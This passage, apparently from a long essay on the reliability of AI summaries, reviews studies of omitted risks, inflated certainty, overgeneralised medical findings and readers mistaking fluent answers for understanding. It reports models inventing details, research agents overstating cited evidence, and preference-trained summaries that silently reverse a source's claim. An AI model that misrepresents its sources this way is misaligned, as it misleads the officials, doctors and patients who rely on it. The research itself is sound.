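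On average, the summaries left out 51.6 percent of the 19 central details the researchers had listed, according to The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026). Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit anyone.

The models had plenty of room to describe the 25-second film. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, a Czech account of the study, reports that the prompt was neutral, asked for everything important and required at least 300 words. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* notes that some summaries even claimed there was no pedestrian, so the models may never have recognised the collision. Missing an event in a video is a different problem from reading about winter travel times and leaving them out, although the reader ends up equally uninformed. We can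 therefore infer little from this result about how models handle written reports.

The second half of the study tested memory, though news coverage makes it easy to confuse with the first half. The analysis covered 328 people who watched a video and read a ChatGPT summary of it one or two days later. Some read a version in which the researchers had changed one fact, turning a stop sign into a yield sign or the reverse. When asked what they remembered from the video itself, 83.6 percent of people who read the accurate summary named the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read the altered one. Techno-Science adds that telling readers an AI had written the summary did not significantly reduce the effect. Among readers of the altered summary, 46.3 percent of those who believed software had written it answered correctly, compared with 43.4 percent of those who believed a professional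 had.

So a false statement, rather than an omission, changed people's memories. TecnoAndroid also reports that participants correctly answered 96.6 percent of control questions, which concerned details the summary did not mention, such as the time of day. People who had seen the video apparently still remembered details that the summary left out. This suggests that omission mainly harms people who never see the original, and someone who asks a chatbot to condense sixty pages usually does not read them.

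Written reports can mislead memory in the same way. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and examined how an AI-generated police report affected what participants remembered. In a conference abstract, Spearing and colleagues report that errors in such a report can distort people's memory and view of an incident.

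### Whether a second model would help

An official who worries about omissions might put her question to other chatbots as well. This helps less the more the models leave out the same things. If each of three models has an even chance of missing a particular risk and their omissions are unrelated, all three miss it one time in eight. If they always miss the same risks, all three miss it half the time, so asking the extra models makes the official more confident but no more likely to learn of the risk.

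The video study provides a little evidence that models leave out the same details. ChatGPT left out 52.1 percent of the central details and Gemini 51.1 percent. The totals are similar, but each model could have left out different details. The collision is stronger evidence because it was missing from 19 of 20 summaries. Each model must have left it out at least nine times out of ten, so comparing the two models' summaries would almost never have revealed the omission.

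The models did differ in their mistakes. Centrum.cz reports critical inaccuracies in 30 percent of ChatGPT's summaries and all of Gemini's, and invented details in 70 percent of ChatGPT's and 50 percent of Gemini's. Consulting a second model may therefore help readers catch false statements more than omissions. If two answers contradict each other, the reader knows that at least one is wrong, but if both omit the same thing, they appear to agree. The evidence covers only two products and two very similar short videos, so this is not a settled finding, but it is worth testing on written briefings.

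The language of the question can also change what a model brings up. *Climate Change Rooted in Language* (Provost, Cardenas and Dash, 2025) compared the causes, problems and solutions GPT-4o presented when asked about climate change in German, Hindi and Spanish. The German answers were concise and prioritised technology and economic factors over social concerns. The Hindi answers emphasised regional problems such as air pollution and water quality, but gave fewer figures. The Spanish answers were generally less detailed and emphasised personal awareness.

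Some of this may be sensible, since many people who write in Hindi live where air pollution is an urgent problem. But two officials who prepare for an international meeting with the same chatbot in different languages could arrive with different ideas of the main problems. Provost and colleagues interpreted the answers themselves and did not compare them with a specialist's list, so their work shows that the emphasis varied but cannot show which language left out something important. It does suggest that asking again in another language might bring up considerations that a second model would not.

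### What a comparison with experts would need

None of these studies compares a model's list of risks with one that specialists compiled. Pastorino and Moosavi compared machine summaries with human ones, and Sim and colleagues compared summaries with a video. Those comparisons are easier because the source limits what a good summary can contain, whereas a county asking what could go wrong with a sea wall has no document that lists every risk.

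A fair test would have engineers, ambulance managers and residents write their lists before seeing any model's answer. Judges who did not know where each item came from would then match the lists and count the items named only by the people and those named only by the model. They would also weight the items by importance, because leaving out the ambulance matters more than leaving out that the wall may need repainting. The researchers would need to ask each model the question many times, since its list can change from one answer to the next.

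Even then, the experts' list would be an imperfect standard. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which specialists had overlooked ways a disaster could happen. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for separate safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Designers of dams and levees had not foreseen that these defences would encourage building on flood plains. Floods became rarer, but the extra building raised average yearly losses. If the county's engineers had not thought of new houses behind the sea wall, a model that warned about them would be marked as raising a false alarm.

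### Why some risks come first

The most obvious explanation for which risks a model names is how often people write about them. In training text, cost overruns and delays often follow phrases such as "the main risks of this project are". A risk specific to one project, such as snow on a particular hill road, rarely appears there, so a model is unlikely to mention it unless the user's document does.

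Something similar seems to happen in people. Slovic and colleagues describe American research on 41 causes of death. In a population of 205 million, about 24,600 people died by suicide each year and 18,860 by homicide. In the months the researchers sampled, a newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, ran 36 articles about suicide and 329 about homicide. In one experiment, 30 percent of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was the more common cause. Across all 41 causes, people's estimates closely followed newspaper coverage, even after the researchers allowed for the true number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues add that public concern could also influence what newspapers cover.

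A language model trained on such newspapers could pick up the same imbalance, but this is an untested analogy. GPT-4o's different answers in German, Hindi and Spanish would fit the explanation, since people write about different problems in different languages, but Provost and colleagues did not examine the training text. A direct test would count how often each risk appears in that text and check whether the count predicts the model's list.

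A model may also leave out a risk because of where it appears in the source. The model might draw mainly on the opening of a long document, where authors put their case, and neglect the chapters on what could go wrong. Researchers could test this by moving the chapter on winter travel times to the front of the maternity proposal and asking for the summary again. They can't tell from the videos whether position matters, because the collision, which came in the middle of the action, may also have been the hardest part to recognise.

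Post-training for safety is another possible cause. If human raters reward familiar cautions, such as advice to consult a lawyer or protect personal data, a model may learn to add them to everything. Its answers would then look careful, but the warnings would apply equally to any project in any county. Comparing the same model's risk lists before and after this training would show whether the training is the cause. None of the studies above made this comparison.

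Pastorino and Moosavi offer some evidence that training matters. Models with extra training on the BBC summaries had lower framing rates than their base versions, probably by 8 to 19 percentage points. Within model families, the larger models framed slightly less, which suggests that size alone does not produce the slant. But the extra training changed several things at once, including length and style, so the comparison does not show which kind of text or reward makes a model emphasize one consideration over another.

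### Risks that people forget

Models may also name risks that people would have missed. This could help people like the students and mechanics in the fault-tree experiment, who did badly because nobody reminded them of the missing branches. A chatbot can list twenty possible causes in a few seconds, and support theory predicts that people will give each one more weight once it is listed separately.

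People's own experience is also a narrow guide to risk. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates's 1962 finding that residents of flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". The largest recent flood seemed to limit how large a loss managers thought they should worry about. A model trained on accounts of floods worldwide has no such limit, and could prompt the county to consider what would happen if the water rose a metre higher than anyone there remembers.

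Some evidence suggests that people learn well from machine summaries. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on factual tests than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. But such tests don't show whether readers notice what a text leaves out, and they use questions whose answers the researchers already know. For risks, the more relevant test would compare an official who has a chatbot's list with the same official who instead has an hour to think or a colleague to ask.

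Longer lists can also distort how likely a risk seems. Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. In the 1970s, leading scientists in genetic engineering publicly raised the remote danger of contamination by new organisms, and soon regretted it as public debate moved from hypothetical accidents to frightening scenarios. A chatbot's list could have this effect on a small scale. If it puts a tsunami and a blocked ambulance route in identical bullet points, the official has no indication that the route might be blocked every winter while the tsunami perhaps never happens.

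## How uncertainty is lost when a model rewrites or summarises

When a model rewrites a source, it can lose information about how likely something is, even if the source makes this clear. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist had seen extra empty space behind the breastbone and named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, as one of the possible explanations. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease.

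The space, the disease and a possible link between them are all in the original, but a doctor who read only the model's paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had merely suggested.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues call such a change certainty distortion. In principle, it is a subtraction. If c(x) is how certain a text x sounds, from 0 to 1, the difference between an original text o and its rewritten version m is

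δ = c(m) − c(o)

A positive δ means inflation, a negative δ means deflation, and zero means the rewrite kept the certainty of the source. If the X-ray sentence scored 0.4 and its paraphrase 0.9, δ would be 0.5. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

A single sentence is hard to score reliably. Older automatic scorers gave almost every text a high score, so the researchers had a model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly. The model receives them as Text A and Text B, with nothing to show which is the original. It lists what makes each sound sure or unsure, then picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The researchers repeat this with the texts swapped, because the order can affect a model's answer. If the model picks the same text both times but with different strength, they use the weaker answer. If it picks different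 texts, they count the pair as unchanged.

To check the method, 129 people judged a total of 240 pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. GPT-5.4-mini's answers still matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34. The measure is therefore better suited to averages over hundreds of sentences than to judging a single sentence.

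### How often models changed it

The researchers used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as *The New York Times* might report it, and each radiology sentence in plain language for a patient. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source.

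| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often with scientific findings, and Llama deflated radiology sentences more often than it inflated them.

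Some imbalance could arise by accident, because a tentative sentence has more room to become firmer than a confident one. The comparison therefore used equal numbers of tentative and confident sentences. In science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano made 50 to 75 percent of the tentative sentences firmer, but weakened only 20 to 50 percent of the confident ones.

Larger models did not solve the problem. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 percent of findings, well below Claude Haiku's 74.8 percent. But GPT-5.4 changed 46.1 percent, slightly more than its nano version. For radiology paraphrases, a larger model did not consistently do better.

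The rates were lower for whole documents. When the models worked on 500 academic abstracts, 15 to 25 percent of the claims changed in certainty, and claims became firmer 3 to 11 times as often as they became weaker. In full radiology findings, 2 to 5 percent of sentences changed in certainty. These figures are more tentative, because the researchers have not yet checked the document version of their measure against human judgements.

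### Rewriting a rewrite

A consultant's finding might be rewritten for a summary, then a briefing, a slide and an email before it reaches a decision-maker. If each rewrite overstated the certainty of 15 percent of the claims that were still intact, and nobody restored the lost hedges, 52 percent of the claims (0.85⁴) would be intact after all four rewrites and 48 percent would be overstated.

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Claude Haiku had inflated 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one round and 40 percent after five. After the first round, it inflated an average of about 7 percent of the remaining intact sentences per round. Had it continued at the first round's rate, the total would have reached 67 percent. With scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first round.

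So the simple calculation overstates how fast certainty increases, probably because sentences differ. A model may drop a weak "may" at once, while a hedge that survives one paraphrase has a good chance of surviving the next. Hedging words were also about three times as common in the radiology sentences as in the scientific ones (4.84 versus 1.54 per 100 words), so the models had more to remove. A real chain would involve several people and models, and each could remove hedges that the others kept.

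### From a study's participants to everyone

A model can also strengthen a claim by extending it to more people or situations than the evidence covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested for this in the ten models mentioned earlier. They compared 4,900 summaries with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three kinds of broadening.

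The most common change was from a limited statement to a generic, a claim about a whole category with no number or quantity attached. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Models also changed the past tense to the present. One study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a type of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. Models sometimes turned findings into advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" into a recommendation to consider the diet for heart patients.

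Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such generalisation. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one under each of three prompts. One prompt asked only for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the last told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
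| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude worse. Across the experiment, it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. The effect may depend on the exact wording of the prompt. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the source, distortion in scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent.

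Peters and Chin-Yee also took 100 medical articles and compared summaries by several of the models with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as nearly five times as many summaries. Odds are the number of summaries with a generalisation divided by the number without one. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had generalised, their odds would be 30 to 70, and odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68 percent of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many.

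### Tests of newer models

Several of those models are now old, and later researchers have mostly measured related problems instead of repeating the experiment. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, however, Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal, and one article is too few to show that the problem has gone away.

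The strongest recent evidence concerns research agents, which are systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT Sol 5.6, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. The researchers use "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify.

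Their software extracts the main conclusions of a report and uses two agents to search the documents the report cites. One agent collects evidence for each conclusion, while the other looks for exceptions, limits and contrary results. The software groups the evidence by topic. A model then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading), and the researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

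On a set of 65 research questions, 27 percent of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions reached that level, compared with 29 percent for the related model Luna 5.6, 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a person who rescored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62 percent of the scores of 3 or more. Two people who scored the same sample also often differed, though usually by no more than a point.

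One report said that a method for training a shared model on data from separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their datasets. In its sources, the method reduced the problem, but performance still fell as the differences grew. Another report combined three ways of saving computing power and said that together they would keep delays under control, although none of its sources had tested them together. Someone writing a briefing could make the same mistake by adding the savings from a hospital merger to those from a new ambulance contract without checking whether both are possible at once.

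The wording of the question also seemed to matter. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the question was which of two approaches looked more promising. Such a question presupposes a winner, and the reports justified one by leaving out qualifications.

Advice based on the 2025 results may not hold for current systems. Peters and Chin-Yee suggested using Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but both Claude agents overstated more than the two GPT agents in this test. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommended a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, because it had greatly reduced generalisations. However, in the experiments by Belem and colleagues, always choosing the most probable word increased certainty distortion. The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't refute each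 other, but they do make it hard to recommend a model or a setting in general.

### What the model has read

An agent can't pass on a qualification it never received. Luna opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, Luna relied mostly on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. When the researchers supplied the full documents, smoothing fell only slightly. It fell much further when they also told the models to match their claims to the evidence, so missing information and habits of wording both seem to contribute to smoothing.

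A model that summarises a paper from its abstract may start from an overstated version of the main result. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an open model from OpenAI to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. Even a faithful summary of such an abstract would state the result more strongly than the discussion does. Because the ratings came from a model, they may share some of the weaknesses under study.

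Models also seem to take broad statements at face value. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, laypeople, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to judge generics, which are broad statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated these statements as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. The paper suggests two possible reasons. Developers may train models to trust scientific sources as a defence against misinformation, and models learn from published papers, which underreport studies that found no effect. A model that treats "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as true of everyone may be more likely to leave out who took part in the trial when it summarises the result.

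### How training may favour firm wording

Post-training could also cause models to drop hedges, if raters favour answers that sound sure. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and others, which found that a preference for words that strengthen a claim emerged after training on human ratings, and that the rating data penalised expressions of uncertainty. But Zhou's team studied models answering questions, so it is unclear whether the same training makes them remove hedges from someone else's text.

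Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested how models summarise at successive stages of their training. They wrote 940 pairs of nearly identical documents. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but in one document of the pair the claim agrees with what the model has learned, and in the other it contradicts it. The model only has to summarise what the document says.

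On sensitive topics such as health misinformation and social bias, summaries by the open model Tulu-3 70B were 90.9 percent faithful after the model was trained on example answers. That fell to 36.3 percent after preference training, which uses comparisons between pairs of answers. The share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without saying so rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent, while the share that merely weakened it rose from 2.3 to 4.9 percent.

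Someone preparing to answer a document needs to know what it actually says, even if it contains a false health claim that many people would want a chatbot to correct. The experiment shows that preference training can make a model's summaries less faithful and the changes harder to see. It does not explain why models change "may" to "is" in ordinary science, where Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's view of a claim and whether it made the claim sound more or less certain.

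Scoring rules may also encourage firm answers. Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer cost a point, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average, so "I don't know" would score better.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from extracts in March 2025. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time, hedged 7.5 percent of its answers and never declined to answer. Tests of rewriting can miss similar overconfidence because they mainly check whether the facts and meaning survive. A summary that says a treatment "reduces" complications can score as well as one that says it "may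 reduce" them.

Finally, models may have learned the conventions of different kinds of writing. In their news rewrites, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite often used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which removed the hedges. GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the researchers' voice, as in "Our results show", and changed certainty less often. Radiologists have well-established phrases for degrees of doubt, which may help explain why models did better with their reports. Belem and colleagues suggest learned conventions and post-training as possible explanations, but their experiments cannot separate the two.

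### What a model's "probably" means

Asking models to hedge more would help only if their hedges reflected how confident they were. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They allowed models to use hedges differently from people, because a model that says "perhaps" when it is nearly certain would still be informative if it always used the word that way.

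The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 3 of 20 did, the confidence would be 85 percent. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase, such as "I think", to find how much confidence the phrase stands for in that model and on that set of questions.

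Within one set of questions, each phrase matched a fairly stable level of confidence. GPT-5's average confidence when it used a phrase differed by 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, from its confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. On a different set of questions, the gap grew to 0.26. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so a model's choice between "probably" and "possibly" showed little about how sure it was.

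The models seemed to rank phrases in a consistent order across subjects, but much of that consistency depended on sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different sets of questions fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader may therefore learn something from whether the model hedged, but much less from which hedge it used.

Ulmer and colleagues found similar inconsistency in five commercial models. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy reached 44 percent. In some cases, words that strengthen or weaken a claim matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, while in others the more confidently worded answers were less likely to be correct. People also use such words imprecisely. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, "possible" stood for anything from a 17 to an 89 percent chance, averaging 42 percent.

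A model can summarise a document without estimating its own confidence, because it only has to keep the degree of certainty in the source. But a briefing often mixes claims from a document with claims from the model's training. When the official reads that larger maternity units "may" have fewer complications, she cannot tell whether "may" came from the proposal or was added by the model. These experiments suggest that the word would tell her much about the evidence only if it came from the proposal.

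### Do people do any better?

People exaggerate findings too. Earlier studies that Belem and colleagues cite suggest that media coverage inflates about 30 percent of scientific findings, so it would be unfair to hold chatbots to a standard of perfect accuracy that news coverage doesn't meet either.

The researchers also applied their measure to human-written news versions of the same findings. Of these, 23.9 percent differed in certainty from the source, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent of the five models' news rewrites. The journalists may have had more information and different aims, so the comparison is only rough.

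The models look better if we count only the claims that became firmer. In their news rewrites, GPT-5.4 inflated 15.1 percent of findings, Claude Opus 4.7 31.7 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 49.9 percent. The estimate for people is 30 percent. It comes from other studies with other measures, but the comparison suggests that some models are no worse than the press.

Summaries written by specialists for *NEJM Journal Watch* did not contain significantly more generalised conclusions than the articles they described. A hospital manager who switches from this kind of digest to a chatbot will probably get less accurate information, but one who switches from newspaper stories may not.

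### Is this just simplification?

Grawitch objects that readers expect a summary to interpret a study, not just shorten it. In his view, Peters and Chin-Yee chose two unusually cautious standards, abstracts from leading journals and summaries for clinicians, and counted any broader wording as an error. He points out that scientists generalise far more freely in the discussion sections of their papers. Peters and Chin-Yee say that some generalisations are justified and they did not judge which ones were.

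This is a good reason not to treat every change of tense as a mistake. A reader who wants to know whether coffee disturbs the heartbeat will reasonably assume that last year's result still applies. But Thelwall's results suggest that in medicine, discussion sections tend to be more cautious than abstracts, and Grawitch's argument depends on the opposite. Singha Roy and colleagues also avoid the problem by comparing conclusions with the evidence in the cited documents instead of with an abstract's wording.

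The five models changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64 percent of scientific findings when they paraphrased single sentences. Simplification does not explain these changes either, since a paraphrase does not have to be shorter or easier than the original, and differences in length did not fully account for them. With radiology sentences, four of the five models changed certainty less often when they wrote for patients than when they paraphrased, so plain language does not have to be less accurate.

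Caution throughout a text can still make it harder to read. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) restricted how three models wrote health summaries and tied the text to evidence. The summaries matched the certainty of that evidence more closely, but they became harder to read and used more medical terms. Keeping one "may" adds almost no difficulty, but keeping every qualification in a patient's record can produce a summary that the patient won't finish.

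### Models that hedge too much

Some models make findings sound less certain more often than they make them sound more certain. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1 percent of findings in its news rewrites, inflating 15.1 percent and weakening the other 31 percent. Llama 3.3 also weakened more radiology sentences than it strengthened.

Too much doubt can also mislead a decision-maker. If engineers write that a sea wall will fail without repairs and a model's summary changes "will" to "might", the county may put off the work. Errors that balance on average can still mislead. When Belem and colleagues told their models to preserve certainty, overstated and understated certainty became about equally common in science, but around 40 percent of the rewrites still differed from their source in certainty. Readers cannot correct for this by treating every claim as a little less certain than it sounds,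 because some claims already sound less certain than they should.

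## Why a fluent answer is taken for understanding

If a chatbot's summary changes "may reduce" to "reduces", the error does little harm when the official reading it doubts the claim and checks the source, or admits she doesn't know enough to decide. Whether she does either depends partly on how the answer feels to read, and chatbots write clear, orderly prose about almost anything.

A decision-maker who reads a model's well-organised half-page on a merger involving maternity units may conclude that the model understands such units well. She may also feel that she now understands the merger herself. Either mistake can occur without the other. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still overestimate her own understanding after reading an answer, while someone who copies out an answer that baffles her has overestimated only the model. Most experiments measure only whether people adopt an answer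 and how confident they are in it.

### Ease and coherence

In psychology, fluency is the ease with which people read and process a text. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were true. A common explanation is that people take ease as a sign of familiarity, and familiarity as a sign of truth. The habit often works, because people tend to hear a true statement more often than any particular false one.

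Clear writing used to be some evidence that the writer understood the subject, because an analyst who had not understood a sixty-page proposal would usually struggle to write a clear half-page about it. A language model writes equally fluent sentences whether or not it has used the relevant parts of the proposal, so fluency is now weaker evidence of the work behind a text.

Kahneman and Tversky found that confidence also depends on how well pieces of evidence fit together. For a 1973 paper, they asked people to predict students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. All the tests predicted grades equally well, but the scores tended to agree in only one of the two pairs. People were more confident when they predicted from that pair.

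They should have been less confident. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, the share of the variation in grades that the pair can explain is

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

If two tests each correlate 0.4 with an outcome, together they explain 32 percent of its variation when they are uncorrelated with each other, but only about 18 percent when their correlation with each other is 0.8. One test alone explains 16 percent, so the second correlated test adds little because it mostly repeats the first. Kahneman and Tversky used the term "illusion of validity" for the unwarranted confidence people feel when a prediction fits the information it is based on.

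A chatbot's answer usually fits together well because one program wrote all of it in reply to one request. For example, a half-page answer to an official about merging maternity units may list steadier staffing, lower running costs and specialists on site at night as reasons for the merger. All three may depend on the same forecast of how many women will give birth at the merged unit, but they sound like separate reasons, and the official cannot tell from the answer whether they are.

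People also misjudge their own knowledge. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device works and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because writing the explanation had exposed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of how things work more than their knowledge of facts such as the capitals of countries, where they know fairly well whether they have the answer. One cause Rozenblit and Keil proposed is that people mistake what they can see or look up for what they know.

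### Overrating the model

When an engineer explains clearly why a repair worked, listeners have some reason to think she understands the machine. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. The models had to improve the performance of a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, and tune the settings for training a machine-learning system. The study used measurements of hardware and numerical behaviour to check whether each change had helped and whether the model's explanation of it was correct.

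Successful changes outnumbered correct explanations by 31 percentage points in the task where most of the causes were hidden, but trailed them by 30 points in the task where the causes were visible. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from their quality whether the model had the right mechanism or a working solution. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because there were only two technical tasks and the 61-point difference has a confidence interval of 33 to 91 points. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and likely ones, and suggests that training on human preferences rewards the lovely kind.

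Longer explanations can also make people more confident in a model's answer, even when the extra length does not make the answer more accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported this in 2025 in a study of people who read models' answers to test questions. When the answers came with the explanations the models normally gave, people overestimated how often the answers were correct. The models included GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old, but the finding is about readers, who have probably changed less.

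Asking people to look for errors may not solve the problem. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators rated answers from several anonymised models over three rounds, with changing tasks and rating forms. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass. However, the study did not vary the smoothness of the prose, so fatigue or difficulty could explain some of this change.

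### Overrating oneself

The best evidence that outside help inflates people's view of their own knowledge predates chatbots. In experiments that Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published in 2015, people who had searched the internet for explanations afterwards rated themselves better able to explain things, even on unrelated subjects. They seemed to count information they could find online as their own knowledge.

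Some evidence suggests that AI help can have a similar effect. MIT News describes research by Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and others on relying on AI for accurate news. About a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at detecting inaccurate news while their performance declined. The team labelled a fifth of the participants "Dependency Developers" because they gradually moved from relying on themselves to accepting the AI's guidance.

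People who read AI summaries in a study by Karell and colleagues did well on factual tests, so an official who feels better informed after reading a summary may be right about the facts. Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that she is more likely to overestimate how well she can explain the way something works. To check, she could close the chatbot, explain step by step how the merger would reduce costs, and rate her understanding before and after the explanation.

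In 2024, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett applied these ideas to science and argued that researchers who rely on AI tools are vulnerable to three illusions. Researchers may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. They may also treat a tool as having no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its makers.

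A scientist who wrongly believes they have considered every hypothesis is like a decision-maker who mistakes a narrow set of options for the full range. County officials who have compared six flood defences with a chatbot's help may feel they have been thorough, even if they never discussed ambulances. Messeri and Crockett based their argument on earlier work in psychology, philosophy and anthropology, and did not measure how common these illusions are among scientists.

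### Right and wrong advice on seven puzzles

The most detailed recent experiments concern what people do with an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

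In one experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time.

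People with access to the chatbot opened it for a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles correctly. The group with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent correctly where it was set to be right and 31.5 percent where it was set to be wrong, including puzzles for which they never opened it.

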